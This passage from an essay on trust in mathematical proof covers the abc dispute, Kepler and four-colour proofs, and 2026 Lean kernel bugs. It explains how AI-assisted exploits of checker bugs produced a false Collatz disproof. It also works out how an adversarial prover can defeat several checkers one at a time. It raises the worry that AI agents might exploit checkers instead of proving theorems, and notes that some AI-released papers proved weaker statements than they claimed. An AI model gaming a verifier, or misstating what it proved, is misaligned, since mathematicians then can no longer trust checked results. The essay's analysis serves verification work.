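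This is better evidence than most of what either side had produced. The project's leader, Fumiharu Kato, had written an enthusiastic popular book about IUT, and Hoshi works at Mochizuki's institute. They had good reason to hope the step would go through, and they had over a year to ask questions. Their failure doesn't show that the proof is wrong, but it's hard to attribute to hostility or haste. However, LANA hasn't endorsed Scholze and Stix's diagnosis. One of its members, Kiran Kedlaya, had concluded before joining that the inconsistency they reported was only apparent and came from a miscommunication.

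Mochizuki has a separate Lean project, which starts with the disputed step. In April 2026 it was early in the first of five stages, and the code wasn't public. Mochizuki considers the logic simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. The existing code covers the derivation of the corollary from an intermediate statement that Mochizuki calls "3.11.5", which isn't in the original papers. Even if Lean accepts that derivation, critics will want to know whether the papers prove 3.11.5 and whether the definitions in the code match those in the papers.

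Aberdein suggests that this may be a "deep disagreement", philosophers' term for a disagreement that comes from a clash of underlying principles. Such a disagreement requires that the two sides share no principle that would settle it. That doesn't seem to be true here, because Mochizuki says that a proof in Lean would be immune to misinterpretation, and Scholze challenged others to check the earlier theorem in Lean. A complete formal proof would probably end the argument, but a proof assistant can't check steps that nobody has managed to spell out.

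### What outsiders had to go on

In Easwaran's terms, the proof failed to transfer. Competent readers who considered the steps were not convinced of the conclusion unless they had also spent a long time with Mochizuki or people close to him. Everyone else had to rely on what Goldman considers the novice's weaker evidence.

Some people looked at how many mathematicians accepted the proof. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported a count of between 12 and 18 who had studied it in depth and believed it, but also reported Conrad's remark that only people in "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for it. Their closeness to Mochizuki is a reason to discount their agreement, though anyone who spends years learning IUT will probably end up in that orbit, whether or not the proof is right. The number of doubters should be discounted too, because a mathematician who hasn't read the proof and doubts it only because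 of Scholze and Stix adds nothing to their testimony. Kedlaya says that efforts to understand the theory stalled partly because so many people believed that Scholze and Stix had found a fatal flaw.

Others looked at reputation and affiliation. Fesenko defends the journal's decision in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes* by listing the prizes of the editors responsible, and says that 90% of the world's experts in anabelian geometry, the field IUT draws on, are based in Japan. But Scholze has a Fields Medal, so prizes don't favor either side. Scholze also complained that people were taking sides by nationality.

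Outsiders could also watch the debate. In *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* (2018), Woit gave his "non-expert opinion" that Mochizuki didn't seem to answer the objections effectively. Goldman's caution about such evidence applies here, since each side said that the other had missed the point. They also gave conflicting accounts of what they had agreed on in Kyoto. Scholze and Stix wrote that Mochizuki had accepted that they understood the theory's substantial content, but Mochizuki denied it.

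Mochizuki's supporters can point out that obscure proofs have turned out to be right before. In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a badly written solution to an old problem in number theory, and other mathematicians believed it had inherited a gap from earlier work. In 1969 Harold Stark reexamined it and found the gap was very minor. But Stark had solved the problem independently and could write out what was missing. Nobody has yet done that for Corollary 3.12 in a way that satisfies the doubters.

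### Errors that trusted experts missed

The abc dispute became public because someone as prominent as Scholze objected. An error can survive for decades when nobody objects. From about 1885 to 1935, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi led an Italian school of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. They had a strong intuition for these shapes, and they often accepted a result because it was clear to people who shared that intuition, even when the written argument had gaps.

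The Italian geometers were often right. Enriques's 1904 proof of an important theorem about surfaces had a gap, but Henri Poincaré proved the theorem by other methods in 1910. Later mathematicians confirmed the Italians' classification of surfaces by proving it again with modern tools.

Other results were false. Severi claimed in 1946 that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. In 1996 Wolf Barth gave an equation for one with 65. Oscar Zariski, who had trained in Rome, surveyed the school's work in 1935 and became convinced that the field needed new algebraic foundations.

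The Italians had real expertise, since people without it don't find so many deep and true theorems. But outsiders couldn't tell the true results from the false ones by reading the written arguments, and insiders who trusted the same intuition did not do much better.

Modern standards of writing haven't removed the problem. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), Vladimir Voevodsky describes an error in a 1993 paper of his that several groups had studied in seminars and used in their research. Nobody noticed that a key lemma was false as stated until Voevodsky lectured on the material in 1999 and 2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky found a weaker lemma that was enough for the applications and published a corrected argument in 2006.

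The other error lasted longer. Around 1990 Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem in homotopy theory, which studies shapes up to continuous deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem could not be true, but he couldn't say where the proof went wrong. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013. Other mathematicians couldn't tell whether the mistake was in Simpson's argument or the original proof, so they quietly stopped using the result, and nobody challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov, who by then had strong reputations.

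Simpson had a counterexample but had not identified a faulty line in the proof. Scholze and Stix pointed to what they thought was a faulty line, but they had no counterexample, and there may be none to find, since the abc conjecture may well be true. Either dispute would have been much easier to settle with both a counterexample and a faulty line. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. He spent much of the rest of his career on proof assistants.

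### How mathematicians check each other's proofs

Even short proofs can divide mathematicians. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether a brief argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x was valid. The argument starts from the fact that, for any k other than −1, the integral of xᵏ is (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1), plus a constant. As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x, so the integral of 1/x is taken to be ln x. That last step relies on the unjustified assumption that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit.

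About a quarter of the mathematicians called the argument valid, and the rest called it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians were. When the researchers pointed out the missing justification to those who had accepted the argument, most didn't change their minds. All of them surely knew the conclusion was true, so they were disagreeing about how much a proof may leave out. The same disagreement could do more harm over a research paper, where nobody knows in advance whether the conclusion is true.

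Reputation can affect experts' judgment of an argument too. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejía-Ramos (2009) showed mathematicians and students arguments with or without a famous mathematician's name attached. In some cases both groups found an argument more persuasive with the name. The researchers argue that authority matters only when readers are already uncertain about the argument, as nearly everyone who looked at Mochizuki's papers was.

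Referees don't check everything either. For *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they review papers for journals. Some published proofs contain steps that neither the author nor the referee has worked through in full. Andersen concluded that such gaps are "while not necessarily few, quite innocent", because referees look harder at steps that seem doubtful. This is reassuring only if referees can tell which steps are routine, and Voevodsky's lemma presumably looked routine to the people who used it.

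Andersen and colleagues (2021) described the habit of relying on checks by several experts. This habit did not help with IUT, because the experts who had checked it gave opposite answers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics that arises because no researcher can personally verify every result.

AI has made this bottleneck worse by producing proofs faster than people can read them. After OpenAI released hundreds of papers in October 2026, an algebraic topologist told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that mathematicians "simply don't have the resources to correct the record". On October 1, arXiv, the website where mathematicians and many other scientists post papers before peer review, had limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the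 limit a stopgap and reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. ArXiv's moderators screen papers without checking proofs, so the limit is only indirect evidence about refereeing, but much of what they let through will go on to journals, where referees have to read it. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

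## The Kepler conjecture: from referees to a machine check

Referees cannot fully check some proofs, even when the author answers every question, because part of the argument is a calculation too long for anyone to do by hand. Mathematicians first faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem. Two decades later, a panel of twelve referees ran out of energy to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, so Hales organized an eleven-year project to have a machine check it instead.

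### The four-color theorem

By the four color theorem, four colors are enough to color any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colors. Its proof grew out of a mistaken one by Alfred Kempe in 1879. Suppose that some maps need five colors, and pick one with as few regions as possible. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three borders meet at every corner. If there are N corners, E borders and F regions, counting the outside as a region, then 3N = 2E, because every border has two ends. By Euler's formula, N − E + F = 2, so 2E = 6F − 12. Every border is a side of two regions, so the regions have 2E sides in total. That is an average of fewer than six sides per region, so at least one region has five or fewer.

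If that region has three sides, we can erase one side to merge it with a neighbor. The new map is smaller, so four colors are enough for it. When we put the region back, its three neighbors use at most three colors, which leaves one for the region itself. So the original map didn't need five colors. Kempe gave harder arguments of the same kind for four and five sides, but the one for five sides left out some cases, which no one noticed for about ten years.

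Appel and Haken repaired the argument by looking at larger groups of regions. They showed that a smallest five-color map would have to contain at least one of 1,834 such groups, and that it couldn't contain any of them. The computer checked a billion cases, according to Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) repeats Appel's story that, at an early talk on the proof, listeners over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 could not believe one that needed 700 pages of hand calculations. The younger listeners' doubts were reasonable, since the part done by hand did contain several small errors.

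In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the four-color theorem had changed the nature of mathematics. Secco and Pereira read him as starting from three features of a traditional proof: it convinces people, a person can survey it, and someone could write it out formally. Nobody can survey the four-color proof, because the calculations would take a person more than a lifetime. Mathematicians rely on a computer for them, and their confidence in it depends on empirical facts about the machine. Tymoczko concluded that this was the first theorem people knew from experience rather than from reasoning alone, and that mathematics was now open to the same kind of error as experimental science.

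Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's long proof doesn't become a new kind of proof because a reader can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed that running a computer is partly empirical, but said the same of any calculation, including one a person does on paper. Tyler Burge later compared the computer to memory. Mathematicians who remember proving a lemma yesterday may rely on it without first testing their memory. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko about how we know the theorem, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

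Prawitz's point matters most to someone who only wants to know whether to believe the theorem. Even if Tymoczko is right, the empirical evidence is about computers rather than maps, and outsiders have plenty of it, because people can check the sums that computers do every day. In Goldman's terms, computers have a track record that a novice can inspect. But Appel and Haken's program had no such record. They wrote it for this one proof, and a reader had to understand it to know that it checked the right cases.

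Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research removed most of this difficulty in 2005 with a formal proof in Rocq, then called Coq. It follows a simpler computer proof from the 1990s that needs only 633 groups. Gonthier points out that a reader must still trust a processor, an operating system, a compiler and the proof assistant, but that these are all general-purpose products that other people test on other jobs. To see what the proof establishes, a reader has to understand about 230 lines of definitions, but the other 60,000 or so lines "need not be reviewed for correctness". The formal proof doesn't make the theorem any easier to understand, and Cook (2026) says in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* that nobody has found a proof that shows why four colors are always enough.

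### Twelve referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no way of packing equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The pyramid's structure is a repeating cube with the center of a ball at each corner and in the middle of each face. An eighth of each corner ball and half of each face ball lie inside the cube, which makes 8/8 + 6/2 = 4 balls. The balls touch along the diagonal of each face, so if their radius is 1, the diagonal is 4, the side is 2√2 and the cube's volume is 16√2. Each ball's volume is 4π/3, so the balls fill (16π/3)/(16√2) = π/√18 of the cube, or about 74%.

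It's hard to prove that no packing is denser than the pyramid, because small clusters can be. Hales (2024) explains in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the balls around a central one can leave it less room than it has in the pyramid. The conjecture says that no packing can sustain this higher density throughout space. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley claimed a proof, and Hales published counterexamples to parts of the argument.

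In 1998 Hales and a graduate student, Sam Ferguson, announced their own proof. It first reduces the problem to a single ball and the balls near it. A program then lists the roughly 5,000 patterns of neighbors that a counterexample could have, and other programs rule these out one at a time. The proof had 300 pages of text and about 40,000 lines of custom code.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, while most journals use one to three. Much of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar, according to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The head of the panel reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was right. They had checked many individual statements, some of which took weeks, and found every one correct. But they couldn't certify the whole proof, and an editor wrote to Hales that they never would, because they had "run out of energy to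 devote to the problem". Hales prints the letter in *Formal Proof* and adds that, to the best of his knowledge, the referees never examined the code carefully.

Spot checks are much better evidence that most of a proof is right than that all of it is. If a proof has a thousand statements, one of them false, and referees check a hundred at random, they have a 90% chance of missing the false one. Referees instead look hardest at the steps they doubt, but this works better for an argument they can follow than for a program they haven't read.

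The full proof appeared in 2006, eight years after the announcement. The *Annals* adopted a policy for proofs that rely partly on computers. Referees check the human part in the usual way, but for the computer part they may look only at how the authors guarded against errors.

### The formal proof

In January 2003, Hales had announced another way to settle the matter. The Flyspeck project, named after the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler", aimed to write a formal proof of the whole result, including the computer calculations. Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi finished it in 2014, working mostly in a proof assistant called HOL Light.

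Part of the task was to show that no numbers satisfy certain lists of inequalities. Here is a small case, adapted from the official account by Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*:

- x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15
- x + y ≤ 6
- x ≥ 5

Multiplying the second line by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts the third line. The multiplier 1.42 is a certificate, like Cole's factors. The Flyspeck team got its multipliers from an ordinary program whose answers were sometimes slightly inaccurate, corrected them with another, and had HOL Light do the sums. An error in either outside program could have wasted the team's time, but it couldn't have made HOL Light accept a false result. HOL Light checked 43,078 of these lists in about 15 hours.

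Other inequalities had to hold at every point of a region. Suppose we want to show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over that range x is at least 1 and arctan x is at most 1.108, so the difference is at least −0.108, which doesn't show that it is positive. But if we cut the range in half, arctan x is at most 0.983 in the first half, so the difference there is at least 0.017. In the second half x is at least 1.5, so the difference is at least 0.392. The team used a more refined version of this method on nearly a thousand inequalities, which it divided into more than 23,000 pieces. This took about 5,000 hours of processor time, and a second run at Radboud University gave identical results.

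Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in the original proof of what they call the main estimate, the most technical part of the text. They also found a bug in the program that listed the patterns, though it had not affected the 1998 result. So the referees were right to believe the theorem but decline to certify the proof. Because the team rewrote the argument so thoroughly, they make no claim about whether the 1998 version is free of errors.

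### Why only the kernel has to be right

HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines. Hales estimates in *Formal Proof* that software usually has about one bug per 100 lines. At that rate, the 40,000 lines of code behind the 1998 proof would contain about 400 bugs, and the kernel about five. The estimate for the kernel is probably too high because programmers write kernels with unusual care, although kernels have had bugs. Logicians have also studied this kernel, whereas few people had reason to study Hales's code.

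Not every proof checker has this advantage. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997) repeats J Moore's remark that the program for NQTHM, an early system, was for some time longer than all its proofs combined, so anyone who wanted to be sure of its results would have done better to read the proofs.

HOL Light protects its kernel with a method that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s for a system called LCF. Programming languages sort data into types, such as numbers and text. In LCF, "theorem" is also a type, and only the kernel's functions can create data of that type. One such function takes the theorems a = b and b = c and returns the theorem a = c. If the middle terms don't match, it returns nothing. A user can write any program to look for a proof of a = c, including one that guesses, but the program can produce the theorem only by calling the kernel on existing theorems.

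Milner wanted to save memory. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes a comparison with a lecturer who rubs out earlier steps on a small blackboard to make room for later ones. But this leaves nothing for anyone else to check, so a skeptic has to trust the kernel that was running at the time.

The alternative is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who in 1968 designed the first program for checking general mathematical proofs. Rocq's developers apply his name to any small, separate kernel. Under Paulson's stricter definition, a system meets the de Bruijn criterion if it stores the low-level proof in full, so that an independent program can check it later. That program can be small and can be written by someone who completely distrusts the original system. Rocq works this way, and Gonthier's proof can be exported as a record of its logical steps.

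People can combine the two approaches. The Flyspeck team recorded the steps of the main argument and replayed them in a separate system, HOL Zero. Hales argues that if n systems fail independently, and each accepts a false proof with probability p, then all of them will accept it with probability pⁿ. For two systems that each fail once in a thousand times, the probability is one in a million.

In 2014 Hales told *New Scientist* that the technology cut referees out of the process and that "their opinion about the correctness of the proof no longer matters," a remark that M-Phi's *Is the human referee becoming expendable in mathematics?* (2014) discusses. He was nearly right, but people still have to read the formal statement. The statement is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a sphere of radius r contains the centers of at most πr³/√18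 + cr² balls. The sphere has r³ times the volume of one ball, so the first term corresponds to filling 74% of the sphere, as in the pyramid, and the second allows for balls near the edge.

People also had to check one step between systems. The team proved in Isabelle that its list of patterns was complete, then translated that statement by hand into HOL Light and used it there as an assumption. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project. Still, comparing the two versions of the statement is a far smaller job than the one the referees could not finish.

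### From 20 years of work to 11 days

Hales estimates that Flyspeck took 20 work-years and produced about half a million lines of code. In 2008, turning a page of textbook mathematics into a formal proof took a week's work, or cost $150 if outsourced, so few results seemed worth formalizing.

AI now does most of this work. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the company Math Inc. used AI in March 2026 to formalize the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions. The formal proof had about as many lines as Flyspeck, and pruning later cut it to 200,000. In August, Claude agents working largely on their own formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they produced 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days.

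Kevin Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize a more modern proof of the same theorem. In his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he says his project also aims to add to Mathlib and help people explore the modern proof, so he still has work to do. Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than £1 million, so the saving in money is less certain than the saving in human time. The line counts exaggerate the difference from Flyspeck. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are generated boilerplate, and Anthropic says the code isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

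Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of the theorem, and says mathematicians learned essentially nothing new about it from the work. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog, said a few days later that the work had "hardly caused a stir". But Buzzard's check would have worked just as well for a theorem that nobody believed. He compiled the code, which took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, and ran a program that compares what a proof establishes with a trusted statement of the theorem. He didn't need to read the 13 million lines or know how the agents had found the proof.

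## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture: errors in the checker

Buzzard didn't need to read those 13 million lines because Lean's kernel had accepted them. But on July 25, 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic announced that proof, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The kernel had accepted it too, as had nanoda, a second checker that Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language.

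### The disproof and the bug behind it

The conjecture is about repeatedly changing a positive whole number, halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 7, this gives 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually leads to 1, and nobody has found one that doesn't.

The conjecture could fail in two ways. A sequence might enter a loop that misses 1, which anyone could check with a calculator, or it might grow forever, which would take a general argument to prove. So a real disproof might contain nothing that a novice could test by hand. Kumar's false disproof also appeared six days after Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, when it was easy to believe that AI had refuted another famous conjecture.

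The bug was in how the kernel handles new kinds of data. A Lean user might define a family tree as a person together with a list of smaller family trees. Because this definition mentions lists of trees, the kernel first translates it into a simpler form. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the translation could drop parts of a definition before the kernel had checked them. Someone could hide a meaningless expression in a dropped part and use it to prove a contradiction. The software that normally prepares definitions for the kernel does check those parts, so nobody was likely to hit the bug by accident. An exploit had to send the definition straight to the kernel.

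On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of False, a statement in Lean that can be proved only if the system contradicts itself. Any statement follows from a contradiction. If 0 = 1, for example, we can multiply both sides by any number to show that it equals 0, so all numbers are equal. Gopinathan's version made clear that the "disproof" had nothing to do with Collatz sequences, because the same method would also have proved the conjecture. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

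### Why the second checker did not help

Nanoda checked the parts of the definition that the kernel skipped, but it had its own bug. When an expression picked one item out of a data structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan reported the kernel bug. Kumar's proof passed a version from before the fix because the parts that the kernel skipped contained an expression that the older nanoda wrongly accepted.

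Suppose the kernel and nanoda each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a faulty proof, as in Hales's example. He multiplies these to estimate a one-in-a-million chance that both accept it, which assumes that they fail independently. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, because an author who makes one isn't trying to exploit the checkers' bugs.

Without independence, the probability is

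p × P(nanoda accepts the proof, if the kernel does).

The second factor can be much larger than q. In lean4lean, a third checker, the handling of these definitions was copied from the official kernel and had the same bug. For this kind of faulty proof the factor was 1, so lean4lean's approval added no evidence, just as a follower's agreement with Goldman's guru adds none.

A prover who searches for errors can defeat even checkers that share no bugs. If each bogus proof has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

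1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ.

That is 63% after a million attempts and over 99% after five million. Attacking the checkers one at a time is much faster. Finding a flaw takes an average of 1/p = 1,000 attempts for the kernel and 1/q = 1,000 for nanoda. If both flaws fit into a single proof, the whole search takes about 2,000 attempts. A third checker of the same quality would make a blind search a thousand times longer but would add only 1,000 attempts to the one-at-a-time search.

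Kumar's proof combined two flaws in this way, though it isn't clear that anyone searched for the pair. According to de Moura, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs were discovered around the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

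### Paulson's criticism and de Moura's defense

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson (2026) argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's kernel does too much. Paulson created the proof assistant Isabelle, whose kernel supplies a few basic principles, and developers build the rest from them.

The even numbers are a simple example of such a construction. Let F be an operation that adds 2 to every member of a set and then puts in 0. Applying F repeatedly to the empty set gives {0}, then {0, 2}, then {0, 2, 4}. The even numbers are the smallest set that F leaves unchanged, so the kernel needs no special rule for them. Similar constructions give lists and trees. If a developer gets one of these constructions wrong, some later proof will fail, whereas a mistake in a kernel rule can let the kernel accept false theorems. The bug in Lean was in kernel code for this sort of definition.

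Paulson also criticizes storing proofs for other programs to recheck, which takes a lot of memory. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda hadn't caught this one. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that won't start when you need it. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs, and recommends HOL Light or the related HOL4 to people who care most about soundness.

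De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, doesn't mention Paulson but defends stored proofs. De Moura says that independent checking still works, since Kumar's proof passed only because of two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. Stored proofs also let the kernel run separately from the code that built the proof, which matters if someone hostile wrote that code. Some people had suggested restricting the programs that send definitions to the kernel. De Moura answered that an attacker could write the proof files directly or tamper with the computer's memory, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions.

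Another bug supports this argument. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it three days before Kumar's proof appeared. According to the notes for version 4.32.1 of Lean (2026), a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. People were safe if they followed the recommended procedure for suspicious proofs, which is to export the proof and check it elsewhere.

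More evidence came from a deliberate bug hunt. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used AI to look for other errors in the kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of the first batch. Selsam then reported three more ways to prove False, which the notes for version 4.34.0 of Lean (2026) describe:

| Fault | Other checkers |
| --- | --- |
| The kernel reused earlier answers in a way that made its verdict depend on the order of the questions | Nanoda rejected both of the bogus proofs that an OpenAI agent built from this |
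| When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it treated it as not being one | Nanoda accepted the bogus proof, but lean4lean probably does not have the bug |
| A memory counter could overflow and corrupt data, on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | The fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs run on, so checkers that don't use it were safe |

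There are now cases of the kind Paulson hadn't seen, although they come from people looking for bugs rather than from someone trying to pass off a false theorem. Independent checkers catch errors that the kernel misses, but nanoda also failed on the second fault, so two programs by different authors can accept the same invalid proof.

Paulson's point about the size of the kernel has held up better. In August, Breitner announced a tool that constructs any Lean data type from five basic ones and proves that the result obeys the rules the kernel would have given it. Paulson recommends something close to this, and had wondered why systems like Lean couldn't do it. The tool also caught both bogus proofs that nanoda rejected. The Lean developers are now simplifying the kernel and the logic behind it.

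### Checkers that come with a proof

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that the real fix was always a verified checker, one proved never to accept a proof of a false statement. If a prover is searching for bugs to exploit, adding more checkers only makes the search longer. But if one checker has no exploitable bug, it will reject every bogus proof, however long the prover searches.

Breitner first tried to have a checker justify each step. On July 30 he asked Claude to modify nanoda to translate Lean expressions into sets. Whenever the checker replaced one expression with another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. After a few weeks this worked for a sizable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made the checker too slow to be practical. His tool for constructing data types was a by-product of this attempt.

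The verified checker that followed is con-leche. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, calls it the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and proven consistent. Its proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out a proof of False as follows:

1. The model assigns a set to every type and a member of that set to every expression of the type.
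2. In Lean, a proposition is a type, and its proofs are the expressions of that type.
3. The model assigns the empty set to False.
4. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

This covers con-leche's algorithm, including any programming mistakes in it. It doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program, or the runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs use different compilers, so an error in one is unlikely to affect both.

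Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with fewer instructions than the official kernel. In November, mathematicians used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But de Moura warns that current external checkers can't handle the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The official kernel, not con-leche, checked the proof, so nobody has to take Claude's word for it and the process isn't circular in the simple sense. If con-leche had checked its own proof, the result would have meant nothing, because a checker that accepted everything would also accept a proof of its own correctness.

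Con-leche's proof depends on the official kernel, which had several bugs in 2026. This would matter only if con-leche were faulty and its proof relied on another kernel bug that nobody had noticed. A skeptic can reduce that risk by rechecking the proof with nanoda, and should also read the theorem to confirm that it matches de Moura's description.

### What a system cannot prove about itself

The proof also assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it can express basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

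Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". Suppose the system did prove G. It could then check that proof and so prove that G has a proof, which is the negation of G. So if the system is consistent, it doesn't prove G, which is what G states. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside the system, so the system proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system can't do.

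Con-leche accepts proofs in Lean's logic, and its own correctness proof is written in Lean. If that proof needed no further assumption, Lean would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if Lean is consistent. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) uses only part of Lean's logic to prove that ZF is consistent. ZF is the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice, and adding that axiom gives ZFC. To show that Lean is consistent, Carneiro's earlier model adds axioms to ZFC for any finite number of "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual ways of building sets. Proving that this theory is consistent would take a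 still stronger one, and so on without end.

Consistency isn't enough, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. For example, a consistent system stays consistent when we add the false axiom that it is inconsistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove the stronger result that a statement about whole numbers, or about sets of them, has a proof in Lean's logic exactly when it has one in ZFC with the extra axioms. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so anyone who accepts that set theory would have a reason to believe a genuine disproof in Lean.

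In practice, the set theory is one of the safer things to trust. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction. The 2026 bugs in Lean's kernel were programming mistakes, and de Moura stresses that Kumar's exploit didn't reveal a flaw in the underlying theory.

### What is left to trust

A tool called comparator automates most of the Lean developers' precautions against malicious proofs, using a sandbox to keep the submitted code away from the rest of the computer. According to the documentation from Lean, it confirms that the proof uses no axioms except those the user has permitted. If a user also runs con-leche and con-ron, the trusted base is roughly this:

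| What must be right | What reduces the risk |
| --- | --- |
| The formal statement | People read it, and comparator confirms that it is what the proof establishes |
| The permitted axioms | Comparator rejects any others |
| The set theory behind con-leche's model | About a century of use without a known contradiction |
| The official kernel's verdict on con-leche's proof | Other checkers can repeat the check |
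| The compilers and runtimes | Con-leche and con-ron use different ones |
| The operating system, hardware and sandbox | Users can repeat the check on another machine |

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits describes an error it found in Lean's compiled code, outside the kernel. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. When the requested position was extremely large, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean also has a command that lets a proof rely on the results of compiled code. By combining the two results, the company proved that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction it "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean displayed its usual check marks. But the command adds an axiom, which appears when a user asks Lean to list the axioms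 behind the theorem, so comparator would have rejected the proof unless the user had permitted that axiom.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard thinks Lean code can provide an important signal, but that AI-generated code needs further tests first. He disagrees both with people who think a Lean check guarantees that a result is correct and with those who think the July bug shows that it means little.

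One reason for such tests is the worry that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an agent try this in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. A year earlier, in a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) had said that AI rarely exploited quirks of Lean to make a bad proof look believable. These reports are only mildly reassuring, because AI has found such bugs when asked. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, whatever the model was trying to do. This seems sensible, since Lean can now recheck a project with all its bundled kernels in a single command.

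## OpenAI's mathematics release: when the checked statement is not the claim

Even a checker with no bugs confirms only the formal statement, which may not be the theorem the prover announced. This became a practical problem on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, roughly 300 of them with Lean code. For some papers, the code proved only a weaker version of the paper's theorem or an intermediate result.

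### What OpenAI released

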